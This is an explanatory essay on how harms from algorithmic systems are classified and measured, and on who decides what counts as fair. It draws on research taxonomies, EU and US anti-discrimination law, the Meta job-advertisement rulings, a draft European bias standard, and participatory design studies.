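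## Harms to the standing of groups, and how they are counted

An underpaid claimant's loss can be measured in dollars, but harm to a group's standing is harder to measure that way. In 2018, Safiya Noble documented a search engine that returned pornographic websites for "Black girls" and treated "white girls" differently. Nobody loses a payment or a job because of the search, but it presents one group as deserving less respect.

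In 2017 Solon Barocas, Kate Crawford, Aaron Shapiro and Hanna Wallach distinguished allocative harm from representational harm. A system causes allocative harm when it unfairly deprives members of a social group of a resource or opportunity, such as a loan. It causes representational harm when its output affects how people see a group and so lowers the group's standing. *Beyond Behaviorist Representational Harms* (Chien and Danks, 2024) gives an example in which only representational harm is possible. A lender's software labels an applicant a credit risk, but the lender approves the loan anyway. The applicant gets the money but may think less of herself because of a label that could be wrong.

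### Stereotyping, demeaning, erasing and classifying

Katzman, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms*, sorted examples from image tagging, in which software attaches descriptive words to photographs:

- **Stereotyping** applies an over-generalised belief about a group. Some software tags female doctors as nurses.
- **Demeaning** suggests that a group's members deserve less respect than other people. Google Photos once applied the tag "gorillas" to a picture of Black people.
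- **Erasure** is a failure to recognise a group or the things bound up with its identity. A tagger erases Muslims if it does not apply "person" to people wearing hijabs.
- **Forced classification** puts people into categories without their consent. Software that guesses gender from a face may record a non-binary person as a man.

Katzman and colleagues treat forced classification as a harm to the individual that can lead to harms to the group. They also list reification, which means treating a social category as natural and fixed. The gender software does this too, by assuming that there are two genders and that a person's gender can be read from their face.

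A remedy for one of these harms can cause another. A developer who removes all gender tags avoids forced classification, but the software may then describe a photograph of suffragists marching as "people", "walking" and "street". When Tumblr banned adult content, it also removed posts from queer communities. Katzman and colleagues suggest choosing a remedy according to how the software will be used. A social media company might drop a tag that could demean someone, while a developer of captions for blind people might decide that leaving groups out is worse than an occasional mistake.

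### One fault, five classes of harm

*Sociotechnical Harms of Algorithmic Systems* (Shelby, Rismani and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 172 articles and frameworks and grouped the harms it found into five classes. Speech recognition can produce all five. The paper cites research that found an average of about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers. Those figures are several years old and are a poor guide to current systems. Still, a Black woman whose dialect the software handles badly might encounter it at home, at work and in court.

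| Class | What it covers | What happens to her |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of service | A system works worse for some groups | She has to repeat herself or change how she talks |
| Allocative | A group loses resources or opportunities | Software garbles her video interview and she misses out on a job |
| Representational | A system's output lowers a group's standing | The software treats her dialect as faulty English |
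| Interpersonal | A system damages relationships, well-being, privacy or control over one's life | A garbled message starts a quarrel with a friend |
| Social-system | A system damages institutions, culture, the economy or the environment | Courts come to rely on transcripts that misreport witnesses like her |

Real users have described the first burden. One said, "I modify the way I talk to get a clear and concise response."

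Separating the harms helps because they have different remedies. An employer can stop scoring transcripts, and a court can have a person check them, without waiting for better software. The developer could reduce the errors by collecting thousands of recordings from Black speakers, but might invade their privacy by doing so. However, the other four classes of harm are mostly consequences of poor quality of service, so adding up the rows would count that one fault several times. Shelby and colleagues accept that the classes overlap.

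### What researchers measure

In *Measuring What Matters*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025) used the five classes to see which harms researchers know how to measure. They searched computing literature for measures of whether an AI system respects any of 11 ethical principles, such as fairness, privacy and dignity. They found 791 measures in 257 papers and assigned each measure a primary harm, based on how the original paper presented it.

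| Class | Measures | Share | What they mostly examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal | 231 | 29% | Privacy, and the system's influence on its users |
| Social-system | 205 | 26% | Whether people can understand the system, and its energy use |
| Allocative | 198 | 25% | Differences in results and errors between groups |
| Representational | 104 | 13% | How groups appear in the data, model and output |
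| Quality of service | 53 | 7% | Differences in performance between groups |

The 205 measures of social-system harm cover only some structural problems. All of them concern information or the environment, and none concerns culture, political and civic life, or the wider economy. No interpersonal measure concerns violence that technology makes easier, such as stalking through a shared app.

The low count for quality of service is less informative, because a gap in accuracy between groups can count as a quality-of-service harm in one paper and an allocative harm in another, depending on what the researchers were worried about. The database search also covered only papers published up to August 2023, and the team stopped adding papers from other sources in February 2024, so the review leaves out later research on chatbots. The review counts published measures, not how often people use them.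 In 2025 *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* reported interviews with 12 practitioners who evaluate systems built on language models. They often could not use the published tools, either because the tools did not measure what they needed or because of obstacles inside their organisations.

Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to a harm that users later experienced. Only 213 of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. No paper discussed using its measures for long-term monitoring, although many of the harms build up slowly.

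### An insult or an injury?

None of the 104 measures of representational harm covered how people interact with a system's output. How much this matters depends on whether such harm is an effect on people or a wrong in itself.

Katzman and colleagues argue that a tagger harms a group's position in society by helping to reproduce a hierarchy, and that this harm affects every member of the group, including those who never see the tags. Chien and Danks object that most definitions leave the causal link unstated. Skewed pictures may only reflect existing inequality, so finding them does not show that they add to it. Chien and Danks define representational harm as a change in someone's thoughts, feelings or emotions that could later hurt a person. Psychologists already have questionnaires for some of these changes, such as the Social Phobia Inventory, which measures social anxiety.

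Defining the harm as a mental change gives researchers something definite to look for, but such changes are hard to observe. Few users will complete a questionnaire after every conversation with a chatbot, and those who do may not be typical. Chien and Danks therefore expect researchers to infer mental changes from behaviour much of the time, which means relying on some of the evidence they criticise. Their definition also makes the harm depend on how people react. If a woman laughs off a demeaning caption and nobody else thinks less of her, the caption has done no harm under this definition, though it is just as insulting.

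In *Taxonomizing Representational Harms using Speech Act Theory*, Corvi, Washington and colleagues (2025) use J. L. Austin's philosophy of language to distinguish acts performed through language from their effects. Asking "Can you pass the salt?" is a request, and someone passing the salt is an effect of it. Likewise, stereotyping, demeaning and erasing are acts, and the harms are their effects. A researcher can therefore score text for stereotyping without claiming to have measured harm.

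However, Corvi and colleagues blur their own distinction by claiming that such text entrenches a social hierarchy as soon as the system generates it. Taken literally, this means that a slur in a log file nobody opens affects the world. More plausibly, the slur is insulting whether or not anyone reads it, but does damage only if someone does.

Insults and injuries are both grounds for complaint, but they require different evidence. When Google's software labelled people as gorillas, the company did not need a psychological study before stopping it. The insult is less obvious when every label is correct. Some image-tagging programs tend to describe men by their jobs and women by their looks, and each description may be true. As with the pictures of chief executives, the complaint then depends much more on whether the pattern changes people's expectations, which counting tags cannot show.

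### Asking people which harms they expect

Before building a system, developers could also ask people what harms it might cause. Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025), in *ECHO*, tested a way of doing this with short scenarios about biased software in hiring and medical diagnosis. The scenarios varied the source of the bias and the party affected: an individual, a marginalised group, the developer or the organisation using the software. Each of 251 students at two European universities judged two scenarios and chose up to two harms for each from a list based on the classes of Shelby and colleagues. ChatGPT-4, which had helped to write the scenarios, answered the same questions.

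The students expected different harms in diagnosis and hiring. For patients, the most common choice was damage to health and well-being, which reached 80% in one scenario. For job applicants, it was usually lost opportunity, which reached 72%. Asked about marginalised groups, the students tended to choose stereotyping in diagnosis and demeaning in hiring.

The study offers much weaker evidence that different sources of bias lead to different harms. Only about 16 people judged each scenario, and just one of the eight statistical comparisons meets the usual 5% threshold. The method is also less participatory than it sounds. The students, most of whom were studying science or technology, stood in for patients and applicants and had to choose harms from a list that other people had written. Tantalaki and colleagues left social-system harms off that list because they considered them too diffuse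 to attribute to particular design decisions, so the students could not report a structural harm even if they noticed one.

### What counts as an AI incident

Governments need definitions too, mainly so that companies know what to report. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) distinguishes incidents, in which AI does actual harm, from hazards, in which it could. The full definition, which the research blog beSpacific reproduces, covers harm that an AI system causes directly or indirectly. It can be compared with two other official lists:

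- **OECD, "AI incident":** injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment.
- **EU AI Act, "serious incident":** death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights; and serious harm to property or the environment.
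- **NIST, the US standards agency, in its voluntary risk framework of 2023:** harm to individuals, organisations and ecosystems, and also discrimination against a group and harm to democratic participation or access to education.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) broadens the OECD's definition of an incident to include near misses and harm to the public interest.

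The OECD's definition could cover slow harm, because an incident can be a "circumstance" or a "series of events". Its term "communities" could also include a group whose standing has fallen. The EU's definition has no category for communities. Illegal discrimination would still count as a breach of fundamental rights, but a harm that the law does not yet recognise would be harder to include.

The greater difficulty is that an incident is counted only if someone notices and reports it. A woman whose phone mishears her every day is unlikely to file a report, and no single error would justify one. The OECD's *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (2025) sets out 29 criteria for describing an incident, which should make reports easier to compare but will not produce reports of harms that nobody notices. *AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) analysed a public collection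 of incidents and concluded that political and physical harms most urgently need attention, but it could not rank harms missing from the collection.

The EU also regulates some uses of AI before harm occurs. It treats uses in hiring, education and essential services as high-risk, and requires providers to estimate risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. This suits structural harm better, because it does not depend on an event that happened at a particular time. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, objects that the probability and size of some harms cannot be calculated, and that official ideas of risk reflect existing views about whose interests matter. The first objection is especially strong for harms that emerge over decades.

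Regulators already handle a similar problem with pollution. They can learn of a factory explosion from a report, but deaths from dirty air show up only when researchers compare death rates across places and years. For speech recognition, the equivalent would be to publish error rates by dialect every year, along with what happened to people whose words the software got wrong.

### Does "harm" now cover too much?

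In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam argued that psychologists had extended concepts such as "abuse", "bullying" and "trauma" to cover new kinds of case and milder ones, a change he called "concept creep". "Bullying", for example, once referred mainly to repeated, deliberate aggression by schoolchildren against a weaker child, but people now also use it for conduct at work and online. Haslam considered much of this change well motivated, but warned that it could lead people to treat ordinary experiences as pathological and to see themselves as helpless victims.

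Research on AI harm has widened the range of things it counts as harm. Shelby and colleagues include annoyance with a voice assistant, and an app that distracted someone at work by showing a picture of their dead mother. Corvi and colleagues class praising a group for being "so brave" in adversity as demeaning, and saying that a group should not get special treatment as erasure. Someone who believes in formal equality could make the latter statement in good faith, and would have reason to object to its being classed as harmful speech.

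Critics can argue that "harm" is now used too broadly to indicate how bad something is. The *ECHO* results support this argument, because students chose "diminished health and well-being" both for patients whom biased software had misdiagnosed and for the hospital. Tantalaki and colleagues interpret the hospital's harm as damage to its reputation. A table that gives both harms the same label is of little use for setting priorities.

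Researchers could keep the long list of harms and rate each for severity, or follow Joel Feinberg, who treated offence as separate from harm and usually less serious. Ratings would help but are not easy to get right. Vei and colleagues cite evidence that curators of one incident database often disagree about how severe an incident is.

The fear of over-regulation has less support so far. The EU's definition of a serious incident is much narrower than the academic lists and repeats the word "serious" to exclude minor cases. The fear would be more reasonable if a law required companies to report every near miss or every harm to "the public interest", because a small firm would struggle to tell whether it had complied.

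The charge that talk of harm encourages people to feel injured is harder to test. The *ECHO* students attended a one-hour lecture on AI bias and harm before they answered questions. The lecture may have helped them recognise real harms, or it may have taught them to apply the labels to whatever they read next. The study had no comparison group that skipped the lecture, so there is no way to tell which from its results. Supporters of a wide definition can point to "sexual harassment", a term that helped women act on an injury they already had, but they cannot assume that every new label works that way.

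This charge is most serious for Chien and Danks. If harm consists partly in how people feel, then teaching people to feel harmed can create some of the harm that researchers go on to measure. The charge is less serious for Katzman and colleagues, because on their account a caption can lower a group's standing in other people's eyes even if no member of the group has heard of representational harm.

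## Who decides what counts as fair or harmful

The students in the *ECHO* study had to choose from a list of harms that other people had written. Someone always has to write such a list or set a threshold, and it is often unclear what gives them the right to decide. In 2016 Amazon used a data-driven system to choose which American neighbourhoods would get free same-day delivery. The company said the choices were based on efficiency and cost. Reporters found that Black residents were less than half as likely as white residents to live in a qualifying neighbourhood. Narayanan thinks the result was unjust because it perpetuated inequalities produced by segregation and unequal incomes, but doubts that scholarship can settle how much disparity would have been acceptable.

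Suppose Amazon's service reached 80% of a city's white residents and 40% of its Black residents. Equal coverage would require Amazon to reach 80% of both groups, and a four-fifths rule would require it to reach 64% of Black residents. A rule that compared only neighbourhoods with the same expected profit might require no change. Narayanan argues that researchers can supply a definition of fairness to support almost any answer. On this view, democratic politics, including public argument as well as elections, should decide how far Amazon should make up for centuries of injustice.

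Narayanan argues that choosing a system's goals is a value judgement that the engineers who build a model for a public agency have no authority to make. Narayanan also argues that people will resist a fairness criterion they dislike, however well philosophers defend it. Narayanan complains that fairness researchers have mostly avoided trying to change public opinion, sometimes because they think marginalised people have waited long enough.

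What happened next at Amazon partly supports this. Politicians in Boston, New York and Chicago complained, and the company soon extended the service to areas it had left out. Public pressure achieved this when no metric had, but it depended on journalists mapping the service, and Amazon was free to ignore it.

### What a majority may decide

But majorities have often voted to keep minorities at a disadvantage. In 1964 about two-thirds of California's voters approved Proposition 14, which overrode a new fair housing law and let owners turn away any buyer or tenant. The Supreme Court struck it down in 1967. The legal scholar John Hart Ely argued in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980) that judges should intervene in cases like this, where a majority can shut a minority out of the ordinary bargaining through which groups protect their interests.

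Narayanan's practical argument doesn't answer this. A criterion that voters would resist will be hard to enforce, but the voters may still be wrong. The argument from authority holds up better, because it is aimed at engineers and scholars, and Ely's reply gives power to judges, not to them. A reasonable compromise is for constitutional rights and equality law to set a minimum that no majority or company may go below, and for politics to decide the rest. Someone still has to set that minimum, and judges disagree about it at least as much as voters do.

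Ameliorative analysis means asking what purposes a concept should serve. It makes people state their purposes openly, which helps others to object, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide what counts as fair or harmful.

### What European equality law requires

European Union law prohibits both direct discrimination, such as refusing to hire women, and indirect discrimination. A rule discriminates indirectly if it looks neutral but puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies it can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

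Wachter and colleagues argue that this body of law is meant to change society and "level the playing field", as well as to stop people discriminating. They conclude that a bias-preserving metric, which a perfect classifier always satisfies, allows existing inequality to carry over into decisions. A decision based on such a metric can therefore create a presumption of discrimination, and the organisation then has to justify its choice. They recommend bias-transforming metrics as the better way to meet the law's aims.

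It is less clear that a body of law's aim creates a duty for each company under it. The EU's Court of Justice has been strict about positive action, meaning measures that favour a disadvantaged group. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a Bremen rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because officials could still take account of an individual man's circumstances. A program that automatically equalises selection rates looks more like the rule in *Kalanke* than the one in *Marschall*.

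In *The Neutrality Fallacy* (2024), Hilde Weerts and colleagues dispute the comparison. They argue that lawyers who class such corrections as positive action wrongly assume that the uncorrected model was neutral. If it was already discriminating, correcting it only brings the company back within the law.

This reply works best when the labels are wrong, as with the supervisors who failed capable recruits. If unequal schooling produced a real difference in skill, however, correcting for it does give some applicants an advantage, so the Court's limits on positive action are harder to avoid.

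### Facebook's job advertisements

Two equality bodies have applied the law on indirect discrimination to an algorithm. The campaign group Global Witness placed real job advertisements on Facebook in several countries without targeting either sex. In France, Facebook showed the preschool teacher advertisement to women 93% of the time and the mechanic advertisement to women 6% of the time, according to *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means* (Napolitano, 2026).

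The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled on 18 February 2025 that Meta, Facebook's owner, was discriminating indirectly by sex. The claimants' lawyers, Prakken d'Oliveira, set out the reasoning in *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited discrimination*. The Institute held that showing job advertisements is a service under Dutch equality law, and that the Global Witness tests were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also held that Meta must monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and neutralise any it finds. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains that the algorithm learns from what users click, so it can reinforce a stereotype that nobody at the company intended.

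France's Défenseur des droits, an independent rights authority, reached the same conclusion on 10 October 2025. It gave Meta three months to report what it would do, according to NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*. Meta said it disagreed and was considering its options. It had told the authority that its system looks for the people most interested in an advertisement, much as a sports brand advertises in a sports magazine rather than a gardening one.

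Meta's comparison treats people's current interests as a neutral starting point. If fewer women click on mechanics' jobs because few women have worked in garages, a system that predicted clicks perfectly would not show women those jobs. The comparison also overlooks that anyone can buy a sports magazine, while a woman on Facebook doesn't know which vacancies she isn't seeing.

Neither body can force Meta to change. The Dutch Institute's rulings are not binding, and the Défenseur des droits says in its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026) that it is not a court and its decisions bind no one. If a company ignores its recommendations, the Défenseur can order the company to act by a deadline and then publish a report naming it. It relies on investigation and publicity, which is closer to Narayanan's public argument than to Ely's reliance on judges.

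### Who writes the European test for bias

The EU's AI Act adds duties that apply before anyone complains. Article 10 covers the data behind high-risk systems, which include those that target job advertisements. Providers must record what they assume the data measure, use data that represent the relevant population well enough, and examine them for biases that could damage people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take suitable steps to detect, prevent and reduce those biases, but the article doesn't specify a metric or threshold.

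A technical standard is supposed to fill that gap. A company that follows a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, comes from a working group on engineering in a joint committee of CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations. According to Napolitano, a provider would have to:

1. identify the groups at risk, starting from the grounds of discrimination listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights;
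2. choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice;
3. fix the acceptable error before testing; and
4. record all this in a "bias profile" within the system's technical documents.

The draft requires the provider to show that the system is acceptable, but acknowledges that no system can satisfy all the metrics at once. It requires testing of the data and outputs but only recommends testing for real-world effects.

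Fixing the tolerance in advance stops a company from choosing whichever metric its product happens to pass, but the choice is still the company's. The summary in DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's entry for the draft, states that the draft's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer" according to their own specification. A company that specified showing each job to the people most likely to click might not regard the skew in Facebook's advertisements as unwanted, though it would still have to consider sex as a ground of discrimination.

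Napolitano objects that only the company and the authorities see the bias profile, so a rejected applicant cannot learn which idea of fairness the company applied to her. Most providers of high-risk systems in employment, credit, education and welfare also assess their own compliance. According to *Standardised bias?*, standards bodies arguably lack the legitimacy to settle the moral questions themselves, but if they wait for companies, unions and campaigners to agree, that agreement may never come.

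The draft went out for public comment in October 2026 and was not yet final in early December. Companies have until 2 December 2027 to comply, because amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for these high-risk systems from August 2026, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The amendments also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, which eases one obstacle to measuring disparities.

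### Disparate impact in the United States

American law has a similar tool, the doctrine of disparate impact. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court held that an employer may not use tests or diploma requirements that disproportionately exclude a racial minority without sufficient justification, even if it intends no harm. Congress wrote the rule into employment law in 1991, and the Court accepted a version for housing in 2015. Selbst and colleagues pointed out that a defendant can still justify a practice after a disparity has been shown.

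The federal government has been cutting this back, as Banks, Charles and colleagues (2026) recount in *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, an essay in the *Stanford Law Review Online*:

- **April 2025:** President Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as possible.
- **December 2025:** The Justice Department repealed its disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money.
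- **June 2026:** The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the federal guidelines on disparate impact in employment are unconstitutional, and that the main law against credit discrimination creates no such liability.

The office would treat a disparity only as possible evidence that someone meant to discriminate. Its opinions don't bind courts and can't repeal what Congress enacted in 1991. Fourteen state attorneys general made the same point in their September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They call disparate impact a longstanding and constitutional tool, and they intend to keep enforcing state and federal civil rights laws against practices with unjustified effects. A state can therefore require an employer to pay attention to racial results while the federal government regards that attention as suspect.

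The US government has also adopted its own definition of bias for language models. A July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, tells agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral, and it gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. This disclosure rule is sensible whatever one's politics, and it would have helped users of Gemini, whose altered historical images the order plainly alludes to. But the order still depends on a choice of reference point, because it defines correcting social inequality as bias, while some critics define failing to correct it as bias.

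### The case for colour-blind treatment

Behind these federal measures is a principle with a long history. In 1896, when the Supreme Court upheld racial segregation, Justice John Marshall Harlan dissented on the ground that the Constitution is colour-blind. His successors in this tradition hold that governments, and usually employers and colleges too, should not treat anyone better or worse because of race. They give several reasons:

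- The right to equal treatment belongs to persons. Someone who loses a job because of her race has a complaint, and the average fortunes of her group don't answer it.
- Racial categories are crude. They put a surgeon's son and a cleaner's son in the same box, and officials who sort people this way for good purposes keep alive the habit of sorting them.
- Nobody can reliably separate kindly discrimination from the harmful sort, and those in power will tend to believe that theirs is kindly.
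- Liability for unequal results pushes employers to hire by numbers. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2009 that disparate impact law puts "a racial thumb on the scales".

Scalia was writing about firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut. Many had studied for months for a promotion exam. White candidates as a group scored higher than Black candidates, and the city, fearing a disparate impact claim, promoted nobody. The Court sided with the firefighters who sued. Their complaint is easy to understand, because the city offered promotions based on an exam and then withdrew them after seeing who had scored highest.

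Colour-blindness allows policies that help the poor. The writer Coleman Hughes, who defends the principle in *The End of Race Politics* (2024), would direct help by class instead of race. A colour-blind legislature could fund poor schools, which is part of what Green recommends, but it could not adopt the racially adjusted scores of algorithmic reparation.

### The case against it

Banks and colleagues argue that removing race from a model doesn't make its decisions meaningfully colour-blind. Suppose a lender's model uses where people shop, bank and live to predict whether they will default. These facts are predictive partly because segregation and unequal inherited wealth have shaped them. The model therefore reproduces racial inequality even though it isn't given race as an input. The courts' other tests don't detect this either, because a model has no intentions and the Supreme Court defines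 racial classification narrowly.

They prefer an anti-subordination principle, which condemns uses of race that deepen a hierarchy between groups but not those meant to dismantle it. The Court has moved the other way. In *Louisiana v. Callais*, decided in April 2026, it narrowed the conditions under which the Voting Rights Act calls for drawing districts with race in mind, and focused on present-day intentional discrimination. Banks and colleagues fear that judges will extend this reasoning to companies. If an employer found that its screening model favours white applicants and retrained it to narrow the gap, the retraining could itself count as discrimination under the reasoning of the New Haven case.

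A defender of colour-blindness can accept the lending example, because the principle never promised equal results. The retraining example is harder to accept. It suggests an employer might be legally safer if it never checked, which protects careless employers along with principled ones. It also differs from the New Haven case if the employer makes the change before anyone applies, since no applicant has yet earned anything under the old model. The legal scholar Pauline Kim argues that this kind of adjustment doesn't classify anyone by race. Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang expect courts to treat most such methods as affirmative action. Where several models are equally accurate, Kim's view seems better, because choosing the least unequal one doesn't deprive any applicant of something the employer owed them.

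Medicine creates another difficulty for a strict colour-blind rule. In the diabetes study by Chohlas-Wood and colleagues, leaving race out caused some Asian patients to miss a useful test. A defender of the rule could allow an exception for health. They could also ask researchers to find the causes that race stands in for, but patients need the test before that research is finished.

Even if Banks and colleagues won the constitutional argument, judges would have to choose between metrics. They concede that disparate impact law offers little guidance when reducing one disparity increases another, or when a more accurate model produces larger gaps. Models also sort people by traits that no legislature has named, such as their browser or apartment number. Courts would have to decide whether any of the resulting groups deserves protection.

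### Asking the people affected

People who live under a system know things about it that judges and engineers don't, and many researchers want them to help define what it should do. In *WeBuildAI* (2019), Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a Pittsburgh charity that passes surplus food to organisations serving poor people. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each compared pairs of possible deliveries, and the team built a model of each person's priorities. The team used these models to cast votes on where each new donation should go. They reported that food was distributed more fairly, and the exercise also showed that staff had been deciding inconsistently.

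Some child welfare agencies use risk scores to decide which families to investigate. Anna Brown and colleagues reported in 2019 on workshops with 83 people, including families in the system, agency employees and service providers. Many were uncomfortable with the algorithms, largely because they already distrusted the agency. For *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare* (2022), Logan Stapleton and colleagues held seven workshops with 35 people who had been through the system or worked in it. Participants worried that risk scores would make existing problems worse. They suggested other uses for the data and some remedies that needed no technology.

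Participants' input depends heavily on the question they consider. The charity's participants ranked deliveries within a scheme they broadly supported, whereas the families questioned the scheme itself, and no choice of fairness metric would have addressed their concerns. Designers can't tell from small workshops how common a view is, but they can learn of objections they had missed.

The usual criticism is that organisations consult people and then do what they had already planned. In 1969 the planner Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of citizen participation on a ladder and counted consultation as tokenism unless it came with some power over the result. Fernando Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 papers on participatory AI design in 2023 and found that most projects asked people for their views on a system but seldom let them decide whether or why to build it.

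Europe's standards process has the same weakness. Anyone in a member country may comment on a draft such as prEN 18283, the bias standard. But in October 2025 the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC allowed the committee to skip the final vote on some AI standards if the public consultation goes well. Comments would then be dealt with in the next version (CEN and CENELEC, 2025). The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI Standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the two bodies also asked for small groups of already active experts to finish certain drafts. If the committee skips the vote on the bias standard, companies could certify products for years under text to which a disabled people's organisation had made a sound objection.

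Giving affected people a vote or a veto would address Arnstein's complaint, but a majority could still override a minority within this smaller group. Blind users and transgender people want different things from photo captions, and residents of one neighbourhood may disagree about police cameras. Whoever picks the participants also influences the result. Participation is easiest to defend when a decision mainly affects a group that can choose its own representatives, and when the organisation has agreed beforehand which decisions it will hand over.
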